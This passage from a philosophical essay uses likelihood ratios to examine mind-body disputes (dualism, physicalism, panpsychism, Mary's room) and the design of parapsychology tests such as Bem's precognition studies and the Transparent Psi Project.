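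Dualists can fairly say that nobody has followed every cell in a living human brain while its owner was making a decision. But they also have to explain how a push too slight to have been noticed could move an arm. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, who isn't a dualist, thinks they must argue that the energy involved would be small. In a 1999 paper that Pitts quotes, David L. Wilson calculated the smallest disturbance that could make a nerve cell fire, for example by opening sodium channels, and found it significantly larger than quantum uncertainty could hide. This counts against dualists who hope that the mind works unnoticed within quantum randomness, but not against those who accept that the mind creates energy.

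People who have studied the brain research disagree about what it shows. Peter Clarke, a neuroscientist and a Christian, called the evidence from neuroscience as a whole "a truly formidable challenge" to dualism. He thought the only remotely defensible version left was one in which the soul acts on the brain for very particular purposes, such as free choice. Cucu thinks research on voluntary action probably reveals a gap in the chain of physical causes that an immaterial mind might fill. This disagreement is about evidence, so further research could settle it.

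Some forms of dualism are compatible with causal closure. Gibb holds that mental events enable physical causes to produce physical events, without causing those events themselves. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* argues that some kinds of dualism are consistent with the strongest closure principles anyone can plausibly defend. Epiphenomenalists, including Frank Jackson in 1982, accept that the brain causes conscious experiences but deny that those experiences affect the physical world.

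### Disputes in which the rivals expect the same observations

Epiphenomenalists and physicalists expect neuroscientists to see exactly the same things. To explain how minds could be physical, the philosopher Andrew Melnyk compares them to kidneys, which are physical in a broad sense although they don't appear in the theories of fundamental physics.

Physicalists also disagree with one another. Some say that pain is a particular kind of brain state. Others say it is a role that different states can play in different creatures, so an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours. Both groups expect an injured octopus to pull its arm away, and they expect the same activity in its nerves.

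Panpsychists hold that consciousness, in some very simple form, is a basic feature of matter. In one common version, physics describes what an electron does, through its mass and charge, but not what it is in itself, which involves consciousness. An electron would then move exactly as the equations predict, and so would every particle in the brain.

In all these disputes, the two sides agree on the probability of every possible experimental result. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Suppose a physicalist puts the odds of panpsychism at 1 to 20, and a panpsychist puts them at 4 to 1. After a thousand brain scans, their odds will be the same as before. A physicalist who cites the success of neuroscience against this kind of panpsychism is citing something the panpsychist also expected. But a panpsychist who thinks that consciousness changes how particles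 move has to explain why physiologists haven't detected this.

### When Occam's razor begs the question

When observations can't separate two views, people often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need to explain the facts. Physicalists use it against dualists, who add minds to the physical world, and against panpsychists, who add consciousness to electrons.

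Part of the principle follows from probability theory, because adding a claim to a theory can never make the whole more probable. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that physics correctly describes how electrons behave and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance that electrons have some form of consciousness. The probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.3, or about 30 per cent. Denying that electrons are conscious also adds a claim to the physics, and the probability of that combination is about 69 per cent. The 99 per cent applies only to accepting the physics without taking a position on consciousness in electrons. If the 30 per cent had been 60, the denial would have been the less probable view. Probability theory therefore favours making fewer claims, but it doesn't favour denying a claim over affirming it.

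Another reason for scientists to prefer simple theories is that they often make more definite predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the chance of exactly five heads is about 25 per cent. If it has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The result is 2.7 times as probable on the simpler theory, whose more definite prediction could more easily have been wrong. This advantage comes from a likelihood ratio, so it disappears when both theories make the same predictions.

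That leaves a judgement that the world is more likely to be simple. In some cases simpler theories later made better predictions, but no such record exists for theories about the inner nature of electrons. The two sides may also disagree about which view is simpler. A physicalist can say that panpsychists add a property to every particle in the universe, and a panpsychist can answer that physicalists have to suppose that consciousness arises in brains from ingredients that have none.

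An appeal to Occam's razor begs the question when it assumes that the facts are already explained. The argument against dualism has two premises. The first is that physical things are enough to explain everything we know about minds, and the second is that we shouldn't assume more than we need. Most dualists accept the second but deny the first, because they think no physical account explains why there is something it is like to taste coffee. An undecided person also has no reason to accept the first premise before deciding whether physical facts explain consciousness, which is what the dispute is about.

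The same appeal is fair when the other side agrees that the extra thing explains nothing. Some medieval philosophers thought that intelligences, somewhat like angels, moved the planets. Once astronomers could explain the orbits by inertia and gravity, even people who believed in angels had reason to stop believing that angels moved the planets. Similarly, a dualist has no reason to suppose that each of us has two immaterial minds that always agree.

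### Introspection and intuition

Critics of physicalism often appeal to what we know of our own minds. In the simplest version, I can tell when I decide to wave that my decision isn't a physical event. An undecided person can accept that decisions don't feel like activity in nerve cells. But to conclude that they aren't such activity, we also need the premise that they would feel like it if they were. We have no reason to expect this, because nobody can see their own nerve cells from the inside, just as we have no reason to expect water to look like a collection of molecules. The feeling is about equally probable whether or not decisions are physical, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Montero and Papineau accept that experience may show us mental causes at work, but they say that showing those causes are not physical is a separate matter.

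Jackson gave a more careful argument in 1982. He imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. One day she leaves and sees something red. Jackson argued that she learns a new fact, and that since she already knew all the physical facts, some facts are not physical.

Almost everyone agrees that something changes for Mary. Physicalists deny that she learns a new fact. Some say that she gains an ability, such as imagining red, and others that she learns to think about an old fact in a new way. An undecided person has reason to accept that Mary gains something, but not that she gains a new kind of fact, unless they already think physicalism leaves something out. So the argument that passes the test is weaker than Jackson's and shows only that physicalists must explain what Mary gains. Jackson later gave up his argument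 and became a physicalist.

Epiphenomenalists have a special difficulty with introspection. If experiences have no effect on the body, they have no effect on what people say or write. People would then say that their experiences were more than brain events whether or not this was true, so their reports give the rest of us no evidence. An epiphenomenalist can reply that each of us knows our own experience directly, without relying on reports. That may be so, but it can't help persuade someone whose own experience doesn't strike them as non-physical.

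The best appeal to experience is that people are conscious at all, which both sides accept, rather than that they have any particular feeling. Panpsychists may say that this would be surprising if matter had no trace of consciousness. If consciousness has a probability of 1 in 100 on physicalism and is certain on panpsychism, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of panpsychism. A physicalist who thinks that the right arrangement of nerve cells is bound to be conscious will say that the ratio is 1. Neither can just assert a figure, because it depends on whether physical facts explain consciousness.

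But each side can offer reasons that the other can weigh. Physicalists can point out that many people once thought chemistry could never explain how living things grow and reproduce, and that biologists later explained it. This is some reason to distrust the feeling that something can't be explained. Dualists and panpsychists can answer that growing and reproducing are things organisms do, whereas an experience is more than anything the organism having it does. Those who find this answer persuasive have some reason to think that consciousness is a harder case than life was, though the same kind of intuition may be misleading them.

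Some philosophers go further and say that introspection must come first, and that we can't use science in philosophy until we have shown that science can be trusted. Papineau replies in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) that this demand makes sense only if knowledge has to be certain. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exclude well-confirmed scientific claims from a philosophical debate. This is reasonable, since dualists rely on such claims whenever they take medicine. But it doesn't justify physicalists in excluding introspection, which they rely on when they describe a pain to a doctor.

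## Finding a test both sides accept

Physicalists and panpsychists expect the same brain scans, so no scan can settle their dispute. Believers and sceptics about telepathy do expect different results, because a person with a real gift would still guess hidden cards better than chance when cheating was impossible. Yet parapsychologists have run experiments for about a century without getting the two sides to agree. One reason is that two people can reason correctly about the same result and end up disagreeing more.

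### How the same evidence can widen a gap

Suppose Anna and David are about to hear the result of a telepathy experiment. Each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of trickery. Anna gives telepathy a 10 per cent chance, and David gives it 0.01 per cent. The subject then gets a score that luck would almost never produce but telepathy or trickery certainly would.

Anna thought telepathy 10 times as probable as trickery, and she still does, since both explain the score equally well. With luck ruled out, she gives telepathy a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. David thought trickery 100 times as probable as telepathy, so he gives telepathy 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Their probabilities for telepathy were 10 percentage points apart before the experiment and are now 90 points apart.

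David responded to the evidence about as much as Anna did. His odds for telepathy rose about a hundredfold, from 1:9,999 to 1:100, and hers rose ninetyfold, from 1:9 to 10:1. More scores from the same experiment wouldn't help, because the chance of trickery limits how much they can show, however many there are.

Suppose the experimenters had first tightened the controls until both Anna and David put the chance of trickery at one in a million. After the same score, David would think telepathy 100 times as probable as trickery, and so be 99 per cent convinced of it. Anna would be almost certain, so they would differ by about one percentage point.

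Tight controls also help when the subject fails. If a real telepath had a 95 per cent chance of reaching the score, a failure would lower Anna's confidence from 10 per cent to about half of 1 per cent, and David's would fall even closer to zero. But Anna's confidence falls that far only if she accepts the 95 per cent figure. If she thinks telepathy works one day in five, a single failure lowers her confidence only to about 8 per cent.

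### Agreeing before the experiment

Anna and David can therefore reach agreement without first agreeing on how probable telepathy is. They need to agree on how probable each result would be under each explanation, and to do so before they know the result. They could proceed in four steps:

1. Agree on the background knowledge that bears on the claim, including what earlier experiments found.
2. List the rival explanations of a positive result, and design the experiment so that both sides think every explanation except the disputed one very improbable.
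3. Write down which results each explanation predicts, and how strongly.
4. Write down how far each possible result would move each person.

Diaconis's *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* gives an example of why predictions have to be made before the test. Diaconis, who is also a magician, watched a young man called B.D. perform at Harvard in 1972. Two onlookers named the ace of spades and the three of hearts. Others turned over cards from a red pack and a blue pack together until one of the named cards appeared, the three of hearts in the red pack. B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card after that in the blue pack was its three of hearts.

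B.D. had not said beforehand what would count as a success. The audience would have been just as amazed if both threes had turned up together, or if the fourteenth card had been the ace of spades. Counting such outcomes, Diaconis put the chance of a success above 1 in 8. He also saw B.D. glance secretly at cards during other tricks. When the audience of about fifteen psychologists and graduate students tried to reconstruct one trick, they couldn't remember who had chosen the card and who had named the number. Diaconis concluded that magicians should regularly observe such experiments. A sceptic who has heard this story has good reason to keep thinking trickery likely until a magician has observed the experiment.

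### Price's jury and the reasons for refusing it

George Price proposed a test of this kind in a 1955 article suggesting that Soal had cheated. He wanted one successful experiment that people could accept without "faith in human honesty", as Time quoted him. Machines would do much of the work that experimenters normally did by hand, and a committee of eight sceptics and four parapsychologists would watch. In 1956 Price suggested eight sceptics and seven parapsychologists instead, because that would look fairer.

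A mixed committee reduces the chance of trickery in a way that a committee of believers can't, because sceptics have no motive to help fake a success. The parapsychologists, in turn, can make sure that nobody spoils the experiment. Meehl and Scriven objected that the jury was unnecessary, since Price's own rule required him to believe that the jurors were lying rather than that the experiment had worked. Price answered that people who would suspect twelve jurors should ask for a larger jury. This is a good answer, but it required him to drop the article's claim that telepathy was impossible. The machines mattered because even a large jury is little protection against a trick that fools everybody in the room.

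Soal refused because he thought the results would convince people only temporarily. Price replied that even temporary conviction would bring in new experimenters, whose evidence could accumulate. Rhine refused partly because seven psychologists had issued a similar challenge in the 1930s, and parapsychologists had met it without convincing any of the seven. According to Price, they had not met it. The seven had asked for at least two psychologists of recognised competence to direct the experiment, with one on duty at every session, and the experiment Rhine had in mind didn't meet that condition.

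In *The Experiment Should Fit the Hypothesis*, Rhine (1956) objected to Price's test mainly because ESP might give high scores one day and chance scores the next, or keep missing the target, and nobody had claimed to produce it on demand. Price had treated a failure as decisive evidence against ESP, but Rhine held that "negative results would prove nothing at all". He had no objection in principle to the test's physical conditions, and thought that some subjects could learn to work under them.

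Rhine was right that one failure would prove little about an unreliable ability, but that is a reason to hold more sessions. If a gifted subject succeeded in one session out of five, the chance of failing in all of twenty sessions would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. If chance alone produced the required score once in a million sessions, it would do so somewhere in the twenty only about one time in 50,000. Rhine would have had to say roughly how often he expected success, and he gave no figure in his reply. By his own account, a failure would not have weakened his case, while a success would have persuaded people like David. The remaining obstacles were the expense, which Price thought he could raise the money to cover, and the finality that Price wanted to attach to the result.

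### Bem's experiments and the argument over priors

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on precognition in a leading psychology journal. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants were right 53.1 per cent of the time (828 of 1,560 guesses), a result at least that good being expected by chance about one time in 100. With other pictures they scored at chance.

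*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) describes two further experiments, both on memory. Participants saw 48 nouns and then typed as many as they could remember. Afterwards, the computer picked half the words at random for them to practise. Bem hypothesised that this practice would affect their earlier recall, so that they would already have remembered more of the words they were about to practise than of the others.

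Experiment 1 alone can't change anyone's view very much. The true success rate that best fits its 828 hits is 53.1 per cent. By the formula that gave 10¹³⁶ for Mrs Stewart's card guesses, the hits are about 19 times as probable at that rate as by luck. Any other fixed rate gives a smaller ratio, so even a flawless experiment with this result multiplies the odds by at most 19.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied in the same issue. To illustrate how sceptical a reader might reasonably be, they gave precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Multiplied by nineteen, that probability is still negligible. Four independent experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false positive, could overcome that prior, but few experiments in psychology come near that standard. Believers could also fairly question the basis for the figure.

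Their reanalysis of the data did not depend on that figure. To calculate likelihood ratios, they had to assume how large the effect would be if precognition were real. They used a standard assumption that gives an even chance of an effect larger than one standard deviation, which is very large for psychology. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six were inconclusive. Bem and two statisticians, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, answered that such large effects were unrealistic. They proposed giving only a 10 per cent chance to a positive effect above half a standard deviation. With that assumption, they found strong evidence for precognition in the nine experiments together.

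The choice of assumption matters because a theory that allows large effects loses support when the effect turns out small. If every success rate from 50 to 100 per cent is equally likely under precognition, the 828 hits are only about 1.2 times as probable under precognition as under luck. With the assumption that Bem and the two statisticians preferred, converted into success rates, the ratio is about 3.5. Bem's side has the better argument here, because even believers don't expect people to find the picture three times out of four. But neither ratio is strong evidence, and anyone choosing an assumption after seeing the data can choose one that favours their side.

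Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, tried three times to replicate one of Bem's memory experiments, with 150 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't change the analysis afterwards. They found no effect. Luck alone would have produced a better score for precognition 83 per cent of the time. Wagenmakers and colleagues failed to replicate Experiment 1, but Bem objected afterwards that they had used an inadequate set of pictures. *Feeling the future*, however, pooled 90 experiments of Bem's kind and supported his hypothesis. Of the 14 that resembled Experiment 1, 11 had positive results.

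Believers and sceptics could now draw opposite conclusions from the same publications. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (Rabeyron, 2020) describes psychologists who were sure that precognition can't exist and asked whether Bem had unwittingly shown that something was wrong with psychology's methods, since he had used the same ones as everybody else. Pigliucci and Boudry thought Bem's open sympathy with the paranormal was a legitimate reason to suspect his results. They didn't accuse him of fraud, but thought subtle errors or loose controls were the likely cause. Until somebody removes the suspected errors and repeats the experiments, such explanations have the same weakness as Price's accusation in 1955.

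### An experiment that believers and sceptics designed together

*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reports a test based on Bem's Experiment 1 that both sides accepted. In the Transparent Psi Project, a panel of 15 people who accepted Bem's interpretation, including Bem himself, and 14 who rejected it revised the plan over about nine months until they agreed that it was sound. The panel also approved a conclusion for each possible outcome before anyone had collected data.

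The panel settled the dispute over assumptions by using several. The researchers would compare luck with precognition under three assumptions about the size of the effect, including the one that Bem and the two statisticians had proposed, and add a fourth, conventional test. They would draw a conclusion only if all four tests agreed. The experiment had a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting precognition if the true success rate was 51 per cent or more, and a less than 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it by mistake if there was no effect.

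To guard against trickery and error, the researchers ran the program on a central server and sent each guess straight to a public archive that recorded every change, where anyone could follow the results as they came in. Experimenters had to film a practice session and pass an inspection before they could start, and outside auditors checked the software and the data. The auditors found a fault, a server log that kept overwriting itself, but they thought undetected tampering was very unlikely.

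Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. That was about 40 hits below an even split, while Bem's rate would have put them more than 1,100 above it. Under the assumption that Bem's side had proposed, the result was 72 times as likely if people were guessing at random as it was if they could do better than chance. If Anna had thought there was a 10 per cent chance of precognition in this experiment, she should now put it at about 1 in 650.

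Some parapsychologists hold that the high scores of gifted people, called sheep, cancel out the low scores of goats, who unconsciously avoid the target. Kekecs and colleagues checked whether people who did well on the odd-numbered trials also did well on the even-numbered ones, and found almost no connection. The check was weak because each person had only 18 relevant trials. They also found no sign that the experimenter's belief in the paranormal affected the scores, though most of the laboratory leaders were firm disbelievers.

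The panel agreed that, given this outcome, Bem's finding was probably the result of known biases and this procedure was unlikely to reveal ESP even if ESP existed. It left open that ESP might be rare, tiny or dependent on some unknown condition. The experiment could not have reliably detected a success rate of 50.2 per cent. The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023) drew nearly the same conclusion from the other side of the dispute, and complained that the press had ignored the result.

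Not everyone agreed. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project*, the parapsychologist Patrizio Tressoldi, who ran one of the ten laboratories, objected that the project had tested unselected people in an ordinary state of mind, when earlier studies suggested that selected people in altered states do better. That hypothesis deserves its own test, but it can't explain the difference from Experiment 1, because Bem had also tested ordinary volunteers. The panel's agreement on the design and the wording of the conclusion covers the first three steps, but nobody had to write down how much a failure would change their mind.

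The statistician Andrew Gelman had declined to join for a different reason. He thought the effort would be better spent on established psychological phenomena, and warned that a test of a tiny effect has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, which would cause more confusion. The strict rules for a verdict removed that danger. His objection about effort is harder to answer, though the project also tested whether psychologists' ordinary methods can generate a literature about something that doesn't exist.

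### Larger tests with the same procedures

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) took the jointly designed procedures online and tested 26,483 people in three studies. The team also ran the experiment with a random number generator in place of the participants to check whether the equipment produced false effects, and it didn't.

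In the first study people guessed correctly 49.48 per cent of the time in 37,836 trials, so the planned test found no precognition. But the figure was low enough to make the researchers wonder whether people were avoiding the pictures. They wrote this down as a new hypothesis and ran a second study of 127,000 trials to test it, rather than reading it into the data afterwards, which would have been B.D.'s method. The rate was 49.65 per cent, and luck would produce a departure from 50 at least that large, in either direction, only about one time in 77. The third study had 217,800 trials, enough for a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, and the rate was 50.07 per cent.

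A believer could count the second study as a success and look for a reason why the third one failed, but that reason would have to account for much stronger evidence than the second study provides. The second study can raise the odds of any fixed success rate over random guessing by a factor of at most about 22. The third was designed to detect a rate of 49.61 per cent, and its result was roughly 8,000 times as probable under random guessing as under that rate. Walleczek and colleagues call the second result an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon" and think a statistical accident or a flaw in the method more plausible than a psychic effect.

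Few experiments change people's beliefs this much. Researchers in several laboratories registered their plan beforehand and tested 2,004 people for a related effect, the avoidance of unpleasant pictures that a computer had not yet selected. *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* reports data 4.38 times as probable without the effect as with it. That would lower Anna's probability from 10 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

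### Disputes with too little in common

The joint experiments were possible because sceptics and believers already agreed on much, such as how to choose a side at random and how to count hits. Pigliucci and Boudry hold that any argument about the burden of proof needs "a minimum commonality of standards", including roughly the same background knowledge. They blame both groups for the usual impasse, because sceptics too often refuse to consider that an anomaly might be real and believers are quick to dismiss science as narrow-minded.

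The American philosopher Robert Fogelin described the extreme case in a 1985 article, "The Logic of Deep Disagreements". He argued that giving reasons works when people share many beliefs and preferences, including beliefs about how to settle questions. In a deep disagreement, they clash over the basic assumptions they would use to judge any reason, so argument can't resolve it, even if neither side is biased or confused. Fogelin didn't think every stubborn quarrel was like this. A practical way to find out whether a dispute is this deep is to try the four steps and see where they fail.

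Attempts to agree on a test for psychic effects fail because the two sides disagree about what an experiment can show. The parapsychologist Dean Radin, quoted in the Psi Encyclopedia, rejects two assumptions behind the Transparent Psi Project as poorly suited to psychic effects: that observing a system doesn't affect it, and that exact repeatability decides whether a phenomenon is real. Others suggest that a sceptical experimenter's psychic influence can suppress the effect.

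If strict controls suppress psychic effects, the failure of a strict experiment is no evidence against them. But loose experiments often succeed through bias alone, so their successes are weak evidence for psychic effects. Anyone who holds Radin's view consistently must therefore give up most of the evidence on both sides, including Bem's 53.1 per cent. Walleczek and colleagues suggest looking for a difference between how psychic results fail to repeat and how ordinary false positives do. Until somebody finds one, the two sides expect the same observations, as the physicalist and the panpsychist do.

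People who can't agree on a test can still suspend judgement. Rhine recommended this for any revolutionary claim until independent researchers had confirmed it. He allowed that an extreme sceptic could suspend judgement for as long as he liked, but thought that only a very biased person would still do so after decades of confirmations. Those confirmations would have to be independent and well controlled, however, and the replications of Bem's work are a reason to be wary of counting published successes.

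People can suspend judgement about a claim and still use the theory it conflicts with. Medical researchers who assign patients to a drug or a placebo at random assume that nobody can foresee the assignment. They can rely on this assumption without proving that precognition is impossible, saying only that nobody has given them a good enough reason to drop it. Kekecs and colleagues found a more than 99 per cent probability that the success rate in their experiment was below 50.6 per cent, and foresight that weak would make almost no difference to a drug trial.

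The woman and the sceptic can't repeat the prayer meeting, but if she expects the man to rise into the air again, they can agree to film a set number of meetings with a magician present. If she thinks it will never happen again, they have nothing to test. The sceptic can still disbelieve her report without claiming to have refuted it. Both of them expect people to fall in ordinary circumstances.
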